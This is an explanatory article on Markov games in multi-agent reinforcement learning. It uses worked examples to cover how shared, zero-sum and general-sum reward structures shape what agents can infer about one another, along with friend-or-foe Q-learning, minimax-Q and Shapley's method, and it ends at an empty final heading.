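# Shared-reward, zero-sum and general-sum Markov games: what the reward structure tells agents about one another

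## What is a Markov game, and in what three ways can its agents be rewarded?

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several agents acting at the same time in a shared, changing environment. At each step, every agent picks an action, and the combination of actions determines each agent's reward and the probabilities of what situation comes next. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* lists pricing, fisheries, inspection and game-playing programs among the model's uses. Markov games are also the standard setting for multi-agent reinforcement learning, a part of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and reward while interacting with one another.

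The agents in a Markov game may all receive the same reward (shared), receive rewards that sum to zero (zero-sum), or receive rewards that have no fixed relation to each other (general-sum). An agent can know what another agent is rewarded for without knowing what it will do, and vice versa. People often confuse the two when they claim that agents with shared or zero-sum rewards have symmetric information about one another, while general-sum agents cannot anticipate one another.

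### The parts of the model

A Markov game with n agents consists of:

- a set S of states, the situations the environment can be in;
- for each agent i, a set Aᵢ of actions, where one action from every agent makes up a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ when the agents play a in state s;
- for each agent i, a reward function rᵢ(s, a), the number agent i receives when the agents play a in state s;
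- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, by which an agent multiplies a reward once for every step it has to wait for it.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the joint action, not on how the game reached that state. Each agent sees the current state before choosing its action, but does not see the actions the others are choosing at the same time.

*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) uses a toy version of soccer that has all the parts of a Markov game. Two players stand on a grid of four squares by five, and the state records their positions and who has the ball. Each player may move in one of four directions or stand still. The two moves take effect in random order, which is one source of chance in the transitions. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the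 player who was standing there. When a player scores a goal, that player gains one point and the other loses one. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Littman interprets γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move, so each move has a one in ten chance of being the last.

Shapley (1953) introduced Markov games in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe them as the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman brought them to reinforcement learning four decades later. Until then, the field had relied on the Markov decision process, which is the same model with a single agent and can treat any other agent only as a fixed part of the environment. Littman covered only the two-player zero-sum case, and later wrote in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that the general-sum case had turned out to be "really really really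 subtle".

### Policies, returns and equilibria

The remaining definitions are easiest to see in a game small enough to work out by hand. Agent 1 chooses U or D while agent 2 chooses L or R. If they play (U, L), agent 1 receives 4 and the game ends. After any other pair the agents face the same choice again, with γ = 1/2. Agent 1's rewards are:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4 (game ends) | 0 |
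| **D** | 1 | 2 |

The model has one state in which the agents choose and a final state in which nothing more happens. Agent 2 also has rewards, but we can conclude a good deal before specifying them.

A **policy** is an agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. "Always play U" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin between U and D". Randomness can be useful. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent who learns that an agent always makes the same throw can beat it every time. Some policies also use memory, such as one that copies the other agent's last action.

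An agent's **return** is the discounted sum of its rewards over time. It equals the reward at the first step, plus γ times the reward at the second, plus γ² times the reward at the third, and so on. If the agents play (D, L) forever, agent 1's return is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

An agent's expected return in a Markov game usually depends on the other agents' policies, so nobody can check whether its policy achieves the maximum until the others' policies are specified. UoE Agents' *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* (2021), a post from a research group that works on these models, therefore argues that the problem is ill-posed if it is defined only as each agent maximising its expected return. This difficulty does not arise with a single agent.

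A **best response** is a policy that earns an agent the highest return against given policies of the others. If agent 2 always plays L, agent 1's best response is U, which earns 4 immediately. Playing D forever would earn 2, and playing D once and then U would earn 1 + 1/2 × 4 = 3. If agent 2 always plays R, the best response is D, since U then earns nothing. Neither calculation used agent 2's rewards, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the general reason. Once the other agents hold their policies fixed, one can fold their actions into the transition probabilities and the remaining agent's rewards, which leaves an ordinary single-agent problem. This stops being true when the others change their policies as they learn.

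A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Two suspects can each stay silent or implicate the other. If both stay silent, they serve one year each, and if both talk, they serve three years each. If only one talks, the one who talks goes free and the other serves five years. Talking is the best response to either choice, so the only equilibrium is for both to talk, although both would be better off if both stayed silent.

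An equilibrium can therefore be a poor outcome for everyone. A game can also have several equilibria. Murphy's other example is a couple who would rather go out together than apart, but one prefers the opera and the other football. Both going to the opera is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the football. At least one equilibrium always exists. Shapley proved this for two-player zero-sum games with discounting, and Garrido-Merchán reports that Fink and Takahashi extended the result to general-sum games in 1964.

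### Three reward structures

The reward structure is a relation between the agents' reward functions that must hold at every state and for every joint action, not just on average over a game.

Rewards are **shared** when r₁ = r₂ = … = rₙ. Two people carrying a sofa upstairs are close to this case if each cares only about getting it to the top. This case is also called common-payoff, team or fully cooperative.

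Rewards are **zero-sum** when r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = 0. With two agents this means r₂ = −r₁, as in chess or a ten-pound bet. Splitting a fixed sum at every step is equivalent, provided the agents' actions cannot affect the number of steps.

Rewards are **general-sum** when the agents' rewards need not be related in any particular way. Two cafés on one street take customers from each other when they cut prices, yet both gain if the street becomes popular. Garrido-Merchán classes markets as general-sum, along with every system whose agents have separate owners. Strictly, the term also covers shared-reward and zero-sum games, but people mostly use it for games that are neither.

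Because all the agents have the same discount factor, two agents with r₂ = −r₁ at every step also have opposite returns, and agents with a shared reward have equal returns.

Sometimes the situation fixes the reward structure, as it does in chess and for the cafés. In machine learning, a designer usually writes it down and can give the same world different structures. For example, if robots are collecting apples on a grid and every robot scores a point whenever any of them picks one, the rewards are shared. If only the robot that picks the apple scores, the rewards are general-sum, though the grid, the apples and the available moves are the same. Garrido-Merchán calls this choice "the single most consequential line in an environment specification".

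The usual labels can mislead because they describe rewards rather than behaviour. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls a setting cooperative when the agents share a common reward, competitive when individual rewards sum to zero, and mixed-motive when individual rewards leave room for both. Two strangers trying to pass each other in a corridor have a shared reward, but they get in each other's way if they keep stepping to the same side. The cafés, whose rewards are not shared, may keep to an agreement about opening hours for years. Much of the review concerns cooperative behaviour in games without shared rewards. It also mentions a setting in which each agent has a private reward and the aim is to raise the average. Researchers call that cooperative as well, but there the word describes the objective, and the rewards are general-sum.

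### One game, four versions

We can now add agent 2's rewards to the small game, in four versions. Agent 1's rewards stay the same.

| | (U, L), ends the game | (U, R) | (D, L) | (D, R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1, every version** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Agent 2, shared** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Agent 2, zero-sum** | −4 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| **Agent 2, general-sum, paid for L** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 2, general-sum, paid for R** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

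In the two general-sum versions, agent 2's immediate reward depends only on its own action. It gets 1 for playing L in one version and 1 for playing R in the other. Agent 1's choice still affects agent 2 indirectly, because (U, L) ends the game, after which neither agent receives any more rewards.

### The stage game

Agents in a Markov game have to weigh the reward in front of them against where an action leads. The **stage game** puts the two into one table. For each agent i and each joint action a in state s, it adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows:

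Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ × (the average of Vᵢ(s′) over the possible next states s′, weighted by P(s′ | s, a))

Here Vᵢ(s′) is the return agent i expects from state s′ onwards. The result is a one-shot game whose payoff table has one cell per joint action and one number per agent in each cell.

Take the version that pays agent 2 for L, and suppose both agents expect to play (D, L) in every later round. This is only an assumption about the future, made to fill in the table. From the next round on, play is then worth 2 to each of them, and 1 after discounting. The final state is worth 0. Adding these to the immediate rewards gives the following stage game, with agent 1's number first:

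| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **D** | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |

If the agents instead expect (U, R) in every later round, those rounds are worth nothing to either of them, and the stage game is just the immediate rewards. So the stage game depends not only on the environment but also on the agents' later behavior, which is part of what one is trying to work out.

With a single agent, the table is a row of numbers, one per action, and the value of the state is simply the largest of them. Value iteration repeats this calculation with each new set of values and converges to the correct ones.

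With two agents, "the largest" has no clear meaning. In the table above, agent 1's best cell is (U, L) and agent 2's is (D, L), but neither can choose a cell, because agent 1 controls only the row and agent 2 only the column. Garrido-Merchán gives a sharper example, in which every immediate reward is zero and the agents conflict only over future rewards. One joint action leads to a state worth 10 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2, and the other three lead to a state worth 10 to agent 2 and nothing to agent 1. With γ = 0.9, the stage game has one cell of (9, 0) and three of (0, 9). Taking the maximum over cells would give agent 1 a value of 9, but the state is worth 0 to agent 1 in both of the equilibria that Garrido-Merchán lists. Adding the two agents' values does not help either, because every cell sums to 9.

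What can replace the maximum depends on the reward structure. With shared rewards, each cell holds one number, so there is a largest cell, but the agents still have to reach it by choosing separately. One number per cell is also enough in a two-player zero-sum game, since one agent wants it high and the other wants it low. Littman replaces the maximum there with the most an agent can guarantee itself against the worst possible opponent. General-sum games have two unrelated numbers in each cell and need a further rule for choosing among equilibria, and Garrido-Merchán concludes that no replacement works for them in general.

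### Three things an agent may not know

Talk of agents having "information about one another" can refer to several kinds of ignorance, and it pays to keep them apart.

An agent may not know the **state**. For example, a poker player cannot see the other players' hands. Game theorists say a game has imperfect information when the state or some of the moves are hidden, as Murphy explains. In the Markov game defined above, every agent sees the state. In a variant called the partially observable stochastic game, each agent has its own incomplete view of it.

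An agent may not know the others' rewards. A bidder at an auction can see everything that happens in the room without knowing what the painting is worth to the other bidders. This is called incomplete information, which is easily confused with imperfect information.

An agent may also not know the others' **policies**. A chess player sees the whole board and knows what the opponent wants, but still does not know the opponent's next move. Murphy describes not knowing the others' policies as typical of Markov games. The agent then has to learn those policies from experience or treat the other agents as noise in the environment.

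An agent can know another agent's policy without knowing its rewards, or its rewards without knowing its policy. Someone may know that a neighbour leaves the house at 7:40 every morning without knowing what the neighbour gets out of it, whereas a chess player knows that the opponent is rewarded for winning but not which moves the opponent will choose. Game theorists usually assume that every agent knows everybody's reward function. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning usually assume that an agent starts without knowing even its own, and learns about it one reward at a time.

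The small game shows the difference between knowing the state, knowing the other agent's rewards and knowing its policy. The game has only one state, which agent 1 can see. If agent 1 is told which of the four versions it is playing, it also knows all of agent 2's rewards. But to choose well, it needs to know the probability p that agent 2 plays L. Suppose p is the same in every round. Then always playing U gives agent 1 a return of 8p/(1 + p), and always playing D gives 4 − 2p. The two are equal when p is about 0.56, so U is the best response above that value and D is the best response below it. Agent 2's rewards are not part of this calculation, and they matter to agent 1 only as evidence about p.

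## What does an agent's own reward tell it about the others' rewards?

In the small game, agent 2's rewards mattered to agent 1 only as evidence about what agent 2 would do. Agent 1 can sometimes have that evidence before agent 2 moves, if it knows its own reward function and the type of game. In a shared-reward game, agent 2's reward function is the same as agent 1's. In a two-agent zero-sum game, it is the negative of agent 1's. In a general-sum game, agent 1 cannot work out agent 2's rewards from its own, because the two need not be related.

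A player who knows that a game is zero-sum and knows her own payoffs also knows the other player's, as Roughgarden (2017) notes in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*. He adds that each player knows the whole game from the start, so the two don't need to communicate to work out anything about it. The same holds for two agents who know that they share a reward. In a general two-player game the two payoff tables are independent, so a player who knows only her own payoffs doesn't know the other player's.

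### Splitting a game into a common part and an opposed part

A little algebra shows why the type of game matters so much. Write A for agent 1's table of rewards and B for agent 2's, and define two new tables, cell by cell:

C = (A + B)/2 and Z = (A − B)/2

Agent 1's reward is A = C + Z and agent 2's is B = C − Z, where C is the part both agents receive and Z is what agent 1 gains and agent 2 loses. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that every two-player game splits in exactly one way into a team game and a zero-sum game. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) contains a short proof that the split is unique. Two different splits of one game would differ by a game that is both shared-reward and zero-sum, and the only such game has a zero in every cell.

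Kalai and Kalai's example has two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Each morning both choose between the airport, which has 80 customers, and the beach, which has 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1, and they divide the customers equally if they choose the same place. Their profits, with vendor 1's first, are:

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
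| **Vendor 1 at the airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Vendor 1 at the beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so they both go there and make $400 in total. They would make $680 if vendor 1 had the beach to itself, with vendor 1 earning $600 and vendor 2 earning $80. In that case the common part of their rewards is (600 + 80)/2 = 340 and the opposed part is (600 − 80)/2 = 260.

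Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out a fair deal. They take the best cell of the common part, which gives each vendor 340, and add each vendor's value from playing the opposed part as a zero-sum game, which is 100 for vendor 1 and −100 for vendor 2. The totals, 440 and 240, are the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. The vendors can reach it through a binding agreement in which vendor 1 takes the beach and makes a side payment of $160 to vendor 2, who stays at the airport.

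Neither vendor could work out this deal from its own profits, because the deal depends on the other vendor's profit per customer. If vendor 2 also made $3 per customer, vendor 1's four numbers would be the same, but the coco value would be 420 each.

Rearranging the two equations gives B = A − 2Z and B = 2C − A. With a shared reward, Z is zero in every cell, so B = A. In a two-player zero-sum game, C is zero in every cell, so B = −A. In any other game, agent 1 knows the sum C + Z but not how it divides into C and Z. Its own rewards therefore rule out no table B, because for every B there is a C and a Z that fit A.

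In the four versions of the small game, the one-step rewards split as follows, with C written before Z in each cell:

| | (U, L) | (U, R) | (D, L) | (D, R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | 4 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 2 + 0 |
| **Zero-sum** | 0 + 4 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 2 |
| **General-sum, paid for L** | 2.5 + 1.5 | 0 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 1 |
| **General-sum, paid for R** | 2 + 2 | 0.5 − 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 1.5 + 0.5 |

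Agent 1's reward is the sum of the two numbers in a cell, C + Z, and agent 2's reward is C − Z. Within each column, agent 1's reward is the same in every row, and agent 1 sees only this reward.

The algebra also covers games that are close to one of the special types. If agent 1 knows that the opposed part is always between −0.1 and 0.1, then agent 2's reward is within 0.2 of its own in every cell. For example, two business partners who disagree only about who pays a small expense can predict each other's interests quite well, even though their game is general-sum.

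The split also holds for returns. For any pair of policies, agent 1's return is the return from C plus the return from Z, and agent 2's is the return from C minus the return from Z. So an agent that can derive the other's rewards and knows the transition probabilities can also work out the other's return under any pair of policies.

### What the agent has to know beforehand

The inference needs more than it may seem to. Agent 1 has to know the type of game, and its own rewards do not reveal it. Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, show this with a player who chooses a row, a or b, against a player who chooses a column, c or d. The row player's payoffs are the same in three quite different games:

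| | (a, c) | (a, d) | (b, c) | (b, d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player, all three games** | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| **Column player, competitive** | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| **Column player, common interest** | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| **Column player, conflicting interest** | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The row player earns more from a than from b against either column, so in a single round it should play a in all three games. The differences matter when the game repeats. In the common-interest game the column player prefers d, and the pair can settle on (a, d), the best outcome for both. In the competitive game the column player prefers c, and the players have nothing to negotiate because whatever one gains the other loses. In the conflicting-interest game the column player also prefers c, which leads to payoffs of 0.3 and 0.4, but both would do better at (b, d), with 0.7 and 0.6.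 A row player who knew this would try to negotiate for (b, d), but would see no reason to if it thought the game was competitive.

The payoffs in the competitive game add up to 1 rather than 0, so the row player can find the column player's payoff by subtracting its own from 1. Even if it knew only that the total was fixed, it would know the column player's payoffs up to an added constant, and the constant does not affect which outcomes the column player prefers.

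Crandall and Goodrich study agents that see everyone's actions but only their own payoffs, and so cannot tell which kind of game they are in. They want an algorithm that never earns less than it could guarantee itself, coordinates when interests coincide, and compromises when they conflict. Of the thirteen algorithms they compare, only Manipulator does all three, and it needs every player's payoff table. It could do without the tables if both players used their moves in the opening rounds to signal their payoffs, but Crandall and Goodrich expect this to work mainly when Manipulator plays a copy of itself.

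Their algorithm, M-Qubed, doesn't guess the type of game. It mixes three tendencies: playing the best response to what it has learned so far, retreating to a safe strategy when that fails, and being optimistic about what the other player might agree to. They prove that, in the long run, its average payoff is at least what it could guarantee itself. M-Qubed also reached good compromises in many games against copies of itself. An agent can therefore do well without knowing the type of game, but it has to find a compromise by trial and error, whereas an agent that knew both players' payoff tables could calculate one.

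Agent 1 must also know all of its own rewards to infer all of agent 2's. A reinforcement learner that is still discovering its rewards can copy or negate only those from cells it has visited. If agent 1 in the zero-sum version has seen only (U, L), it knows that agent 2 lost 4 there and knows nothing about the other three cells. It also has to see agent 2's action, since otherwise it cannot tell which cell its reward came from.

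The last condition concerns the number of agents. When the reward is shared, an agent in a team of fifty knows the rewards of the other forty-nine. In a zero-sum game with three or more agents, an agent knows only the total of the others' rewards. If agent 1 loses 3 in a three-agent game, the other two gain 3 between them, but their rewards could be 3 and 0, or 10 and −7.

Roughgarden shows how little an agent can learn from this total by adding a dummy third player to any two-player game. The dummy has only one action, and its payoff is the negative of the other two players' combined payoff. The new game is zero-sum, and nothing has changed for the original players. In the small game, the dummy gets −5 at (U, L) in the version that rewards agent 2 for L, and −4 in the version that rewards agent 2 for R. Both three-agent games are zero-sum and agent 1's rewards are the same in both, so knowing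 that the game is zero-sum does not help agent 1 tell them apart.

In a zero-sum game with more than two players, an agent needs extra knowledge to work out each of the others' rewards from its own. A bridge player knows the scores of all three other players because she knows who is on which side, which she could not infer just from the game being zero-sum. Her partner's score is the same as hers, and each opponent's is the negative of it.

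### Three meanings of "symmetric"

People use "symmetric" in at least three senses when they claim that shared and zero-sum rewards give agents symmetric information about one another.

One meaning is that each agent can derive the other's rewards, which follows from the reward structure under the conditions above. "Symmetric" is an odd word for this, though. Economists usually call information symmetric when nobody knows more than anybody else, and that includes two general-sum agents who each know only their own rewards. Shared and two-player zero-sum rewards differ from that case because each agent also knows the other's rewards.

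Another meaning is that **the agents could swap roles**. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, use the standard definition of a totally symmetric game: the players have the same actions, and exchanging the players leaves the payoffs unchanged. With two players this means that B is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The definition cuts across the three reward structures:

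- Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum and totally symmetric.
- Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, is zero-sum but not totally symmetric. The players can trade places only if one of them also renames heads and tails.
- The prisoner's dilemma is general-sum and totally symmetric.

A shared reward does not make the agents' roles interchangeable either. In the shared version of the small game, both agents get a reward of 0 at (U, R) and 1 at (D, L), so agent 1 playing U against R is not in the same position as agent 2 playing L against D.

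An agent in a general-sum game can work out the others' rewards from its own if it knows a rule that converts one into the other. Interchangeable roles provide such a rule. A suspect in the prisoner's dilemma who knows his own possible sentences, and knows that the other suspect faces the same choice on the same terms, can find the other's sentences by swapping the rows and columns of his own table. Swapping works here as copying does in a shared-reward game and negating does in a zero-sum game.

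The remaining meaning is that **the agents follow the same policy**. Neither the rewards nor the roles guarantee this. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or carry on. Their roles are the same, yet in two of the game's equilibria one swerves and the other does not. Agents can also follow the same policy whatever their rewards are, like the self-driving cars that Tewolde and colleagues mention, which all run the same software. Many learning systems train by self-play, which amounts to assuming that the other player acts as oneself would. Knowing every entry in the reward table does not justify this assumption about behaviour.

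### Friend-or-foe Q-learning

*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) presents an algorithm that uses an agent's own rewards to predict how the other agent will act, without estimating the other agent's rewards. Someone labels the other agent a friend or a foe at the start, and the learner then assumes that a friend will try to maximize the learner's rewards and a foe will try to minimize them.

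Agent 1 keeps a table Q(s, a₁, a₂), its current estimate of its own return if the agents play a₁ and a₂ in state s and sensibly afterwards. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write out the steps for two agents:

1. Agent 1 acts, sees the other's action, and receives its reward r. The game moves to a state s′.
2. Agent 1 works out a value V(s′) for the new state from its own table. If the other agent is a friend, V(s′) is the largest number in the table for s′, over both agents' actions. If the other agent is a foe, V(s′) is the most that agent 1 can guarantee itself by randomising over its own actions, when the other agent picks whichever action is worst for agent 1.
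3. Agent 1 moves the entry for the joint action just played part of the way towards r + γV(s′). A step size α between 0 and 1 sets how far.

Suppose agent 1's table for the small game holds the immediate rewards, 4, 0, 1 and 2. The agents play (D, R), agent 1 receives 2, and they face the same choice again. If agent 2 is a friend, the value of the next round is 4, the largest number in the table, and the entry for (D, R) moves towards 2 + 1/2 × 4 = 4. If agent 2 is a foe, the value is 1.6, which agent 1 can guarantee itself by playing U one time in five, and the entry moves towards 2 + 1/2 × 1.6 = 2.8. With a step size of 0.1, the new entry is 2.2 for a friend and 2.08 for a foe. Agent 1's experience is the same in both cases, and neither update uses agent 2's rewards.

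An earlier algorithm, Nash-Q, has to learn more because it doesn't use these labels. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) describes each Nash-Q agent as learning separate tables for itself and for its opponents, then computing a Nash equilibrium from them. Crandall and Goodrich list both Nash-Q and friend-or-foe Q-learning among the algorithms that need to know the other players' payoffs or the kind of game, though friend-or-foe Q-learning needs only the kind of game.

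The labels also extend to more than two agents. According to *Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent assumes that all its friends work together to raise its value and all its foes work together to lower it. This assumption gets around the three-agent problem. If two foes in a zero-sum game are also rivals, an agent that treats them as a single opponent will be too pessimistic.

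The friend and foe labels can also fit some general-sum games, because they do not require rewards to be exactly equal or opposite. Shoham and colleagues say the friend rule suits games in which one joint action is best for every agent, and the foe rule suits games with a saddle point, an equilibrium at which neither agent is worse off if the other departs from it. In the version of the small game that rewards agent 2 for L, the immediate rewards at (U, L) are 4 and 1, the highest each agent can get in one step, so agent 2 looks like a friend.

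But the condition must also hold for the estimates of future return at every stage of learning. It fails here because (U, L) ends the game, and agent 2 would rather keep collecting 1 for L in every round. Shoham and colleagues think it "extremely unlikely" that a game will meet the condition. They add that it is hard to check in advance, and they doubt that many natural games meet it apart from shared-reward and zero-sum ones. I find their doubts easy to believe, since even a game this small breaks the condition.

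In Crandall and Goodrich's conflicting-interest game, neither the friend label nor the foe label fits. An agent that labels the column player a friend expects to earn 1.0 at (a, d), but the column player gets nothing there and will choose c. An agent that labels it a foe settles for 0.3 and never looks for the compromise worth 0.7. The foe label is at least safe, because it protects the agent against the worst case, which the friend label does not. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* notes that playing as if the other agent were hostile makes sense when one either believes that it is or cares about the worst case.

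### Leaving out the estimate of the opponent's rewards

Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Variational Stochastic Games*, reach the same shortcut by a different method. They treat choosing good actions as a probability problem, in which a higher reward makes an action more likely to count as optimal. Each agent keeps a model of the others that gives probabilities for their next actions. In a general-sum game the agent does not know the others' rewards, so it has to estimate those rewards from past moves before it can build this model.

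In the two-player zero-sum case, Zhao and Zhang drop the separate estimate for the opponent, because the opponent's reward is the negative of the agent's own. The agent updates its own values and calculates the opponent's policy from them. The probability of each opposing action is proportional to e^(−Q) times any prior probability the agent assigns to that action, where Q is the action's value to the agent. The two experiments they describe use a shared-reward game and a routing game, so only the derivation supports the zero-sum method.

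The formula goes beyond inferring rewards and also predicts behaviour. If only immediate rewards count in the small game and agent 1 tosses a coin between U and D, it expects 2.5 when agent 2 plays L and 1 when agent 2 plays R. With no prior expectation either way, the formula gives a probability of about 0.18 that agent 2 plays L, whereas an opponent that always chose its best response would never play L. Both predictions use the same rewards for agent 2, and agent 1 knows them exactly, but it still has to assume something about how agent 2 chooses.

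## What can an agent expect of its opponent in a zero-sum game?

An agent in a two-player zero-sum game can work out its opponent's rewards from its own, but it cannot tell from them what the opponent will do. If it chooses the policy with the best worst case, it can still count on at least that policy's worst-case return against any opponent.

### The most an agent can guarantee itself

An agent's maximin value is the highest return it can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does. Each of its policies has a worst case, which is the lowest return the opponent can hold it to. The agent guarantees itself the maximin value by choosing the policy with the highest worst-case return.

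In a single round of the small game, ignoring the future, agent 1's rewards in columns L and R are 4 and 0 if it plays U, and 1 and 2 if it plays D. Its worst case is 0 if it always plays U and 1 if it always plays D. Agent 2 wants agent 1's reward to be low, and it can hold that reward to at most 4 by always playing L or at most 2 by always playing R. So without randomising, agent 1 can guarantee itself at least 1, and agent 2 can keep agent 1 to at most 2. Beyond these guarantees, the outcome depends on which agent better predicts the other's action.

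The gap closes when both agents randomise. If agent 1 plays U with probability 0.2, it expects 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 against L and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 against R. If agent 2 plays L with probability 0.4, agent 1 expects 1.6 from either U or D. So agent 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of 1.6, and agent 2 can keep it from expecting more.

Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap closes in every finite two-player zero-sum game. This is the minimax theorem. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026), μ is the policy of the player who wants the payoff R to be high, ν is the policy of the player who wants it to be low, and the theorem is:

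max over μ of min over ν of E[R(μ, ν)] = min over ν of max over μ of E[R(μ, ν)]

On the left side of the equation, the maximising player commits to a policy and the opponent responds, while on the right the opponent commits first. Since the two sides are equal, a player loses nothing if the opponent learns its policy, provided the opponent can't also see which action the policy randomly selects. The number on both sides is called the value of the game. According to Garrido-Merchán, the Nash equilibria of such a game are exactly the pairs in which both players use a maximin policy.

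### Shapley's extension to Markov games

In a Markov game, the table for the current round has to include the future. Let v be the value of the small game to agent 1 in its zero-sum version. Every outcome except (U, L) leads to another round, which is worth v/2 after discounting, so agent 1's stage game is:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4 | v/2 |
| **D** | 1 + v/2 | 2 + v/2 |

The value of this table must equal v, which also appears in the table. Shapley showed in 1953 that one can find v by starting from any guess, computing the value of the table, putting the result back in, and repeating. For the small game, a starting guess of 0 gives 1.6, 2.32, 2.64, 2.78 and 2.83, and the numbers settle at about 2.88.

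The method works because changing each entry of a table by at most ε changes the table's value by at most ε. Future values are multiplied by γ before they enter the table, so each pass shrinks the error to at most γ times its previous size, which here at least halves it. Every state therefore has exactly one value, and both agents have optimal policies that depend only on the current state.

The small game can also be solved exactly. Suppose agent 1 plays U with probability x, chosen so that L and R leave it with the same return:

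4x + (1 − x)(1 + v/2) = x(v/2) + (1 − x)(2 + v/2)

This simplifies to x = 2/(10 − v). Both sides must also equal v, so the right-hand side gives v = 4(1 − x). Combining the two equations gives v² − 14v + 32 = 0, so v is 7 + √17 or 7 − √17. Agent 1 can never earn more than 4, so **the value is 7 − √17, or about 2.88**. Agent 1 plays U with probability about 0.28. By the same calculation, agent 2 plays L with probability 2 − v/2, or about 0.56, the same probability at which always playing U and always playing D were equally good for agent 1.

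In the single round, agent 2 played L with probability only 0.4. It plays L more often in the full game because (U, L) ends the game. Agent 2 loses 4 there but avoids the later rounds, in which it can expect to lose more.

If the game has a fixed number of steps, the calculation takes one pass through them instead of repeating until it settles. In *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start at the last step, solve the table for each state, and work backwards. Solving each table is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

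### Learning the guarantee from experience

Shapley's method needs the transition probabilities and all the rewards in advance, but minimax-Q, which Littman introduced in 1994, does not. It makes the same update as friend-or-foe Q-learning with the other agent labelled a foe, using the maximin value of the next state. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it as the model-free counterpart of Shapley's method. In the small game, its Q-values for (U, L), (U, R), (D, L) and (D, R) should settle at about 4, 1.44, 2.44 and 3.44.

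*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives two conditions for convergence. The agents must keep trying every pair of actions in every state, and the step sizes must shrink at the right speed. The sum of the step sizes must be infinite, so that the agent can recover from any bad starting estimate, but the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise averages out. Szepesvári and Littman proved convergence in 1999, which Littman's original paper had not done.

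Minimax-Q uses the state, the agent's own rewards and the opponent's past actions. It never estimates what the opponent will do next.

Yueh and colleagues study how much an agent loses while it learns, which is hard to judge from long-run convergence alone. Their agent keeps a probability for each game it might be playing. At the start of every episode it draws a game from those probabilities, plays an equilibrium policy for that game, and updates the probabilities with what it sees. The agent's regret is the value of the true game minus what it earned, summed over K episodes. Against any opponent, its expected regret is at most 37HS√(ABHK log(SABHK)), where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, and A and B the numbers of actions.

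The bound grows roughly with the square root of K, so the bound on the average shortfall per episode roughly halves each time the number of episodes quadruples. The expectation is over games drawn from the agent's starting beliefs, so the result assumes those beliefs are sensible.

### Why separately trained agents need not agree on an equilibrium

A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but two players who have prepared for different ones can still play each other safely. Suppose (μ, ν) and (μ′, ν′) are both equilibria, and let R be agent 1's expected return. Then:

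R(μ, ν) ≥ R(μ′, ν) ≥ R(μ′, ν′) ≥ R(μ, ν′) ≥ R(μ, ν)

The first step holds because μ is a best response to ν, so agent 1 can't gain by switching to μ′. The next holds because ν′ is a best response to μ′, so agent 2 can't push agent 1's return any lower by using ν instead. The last two steps hold for the same reasons, with the two equilibria swapped. The chain begins and ends with the same return, so all four returns are equal. The pairs (μ, ν′) and (μ′, ν) are therefore equilibria too.

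Suppose chess is a draw with perfect play. One program has learned a policy that never loses as White, and another, trained separately, has learned one that never loses as Black. The game between them is a draw, even if each trained against a different style of play.

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) adds that the equilibria of a zero-sum game form a convex set. For instance, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two equilibrium policies still has an equilibrium policy. Garrido-Merchán says that these properties do not carry over to other games. Even two agents with a shared reward can each learn a good convention and still fail to coordinate when they meet.

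### A guarantee is not a forecast

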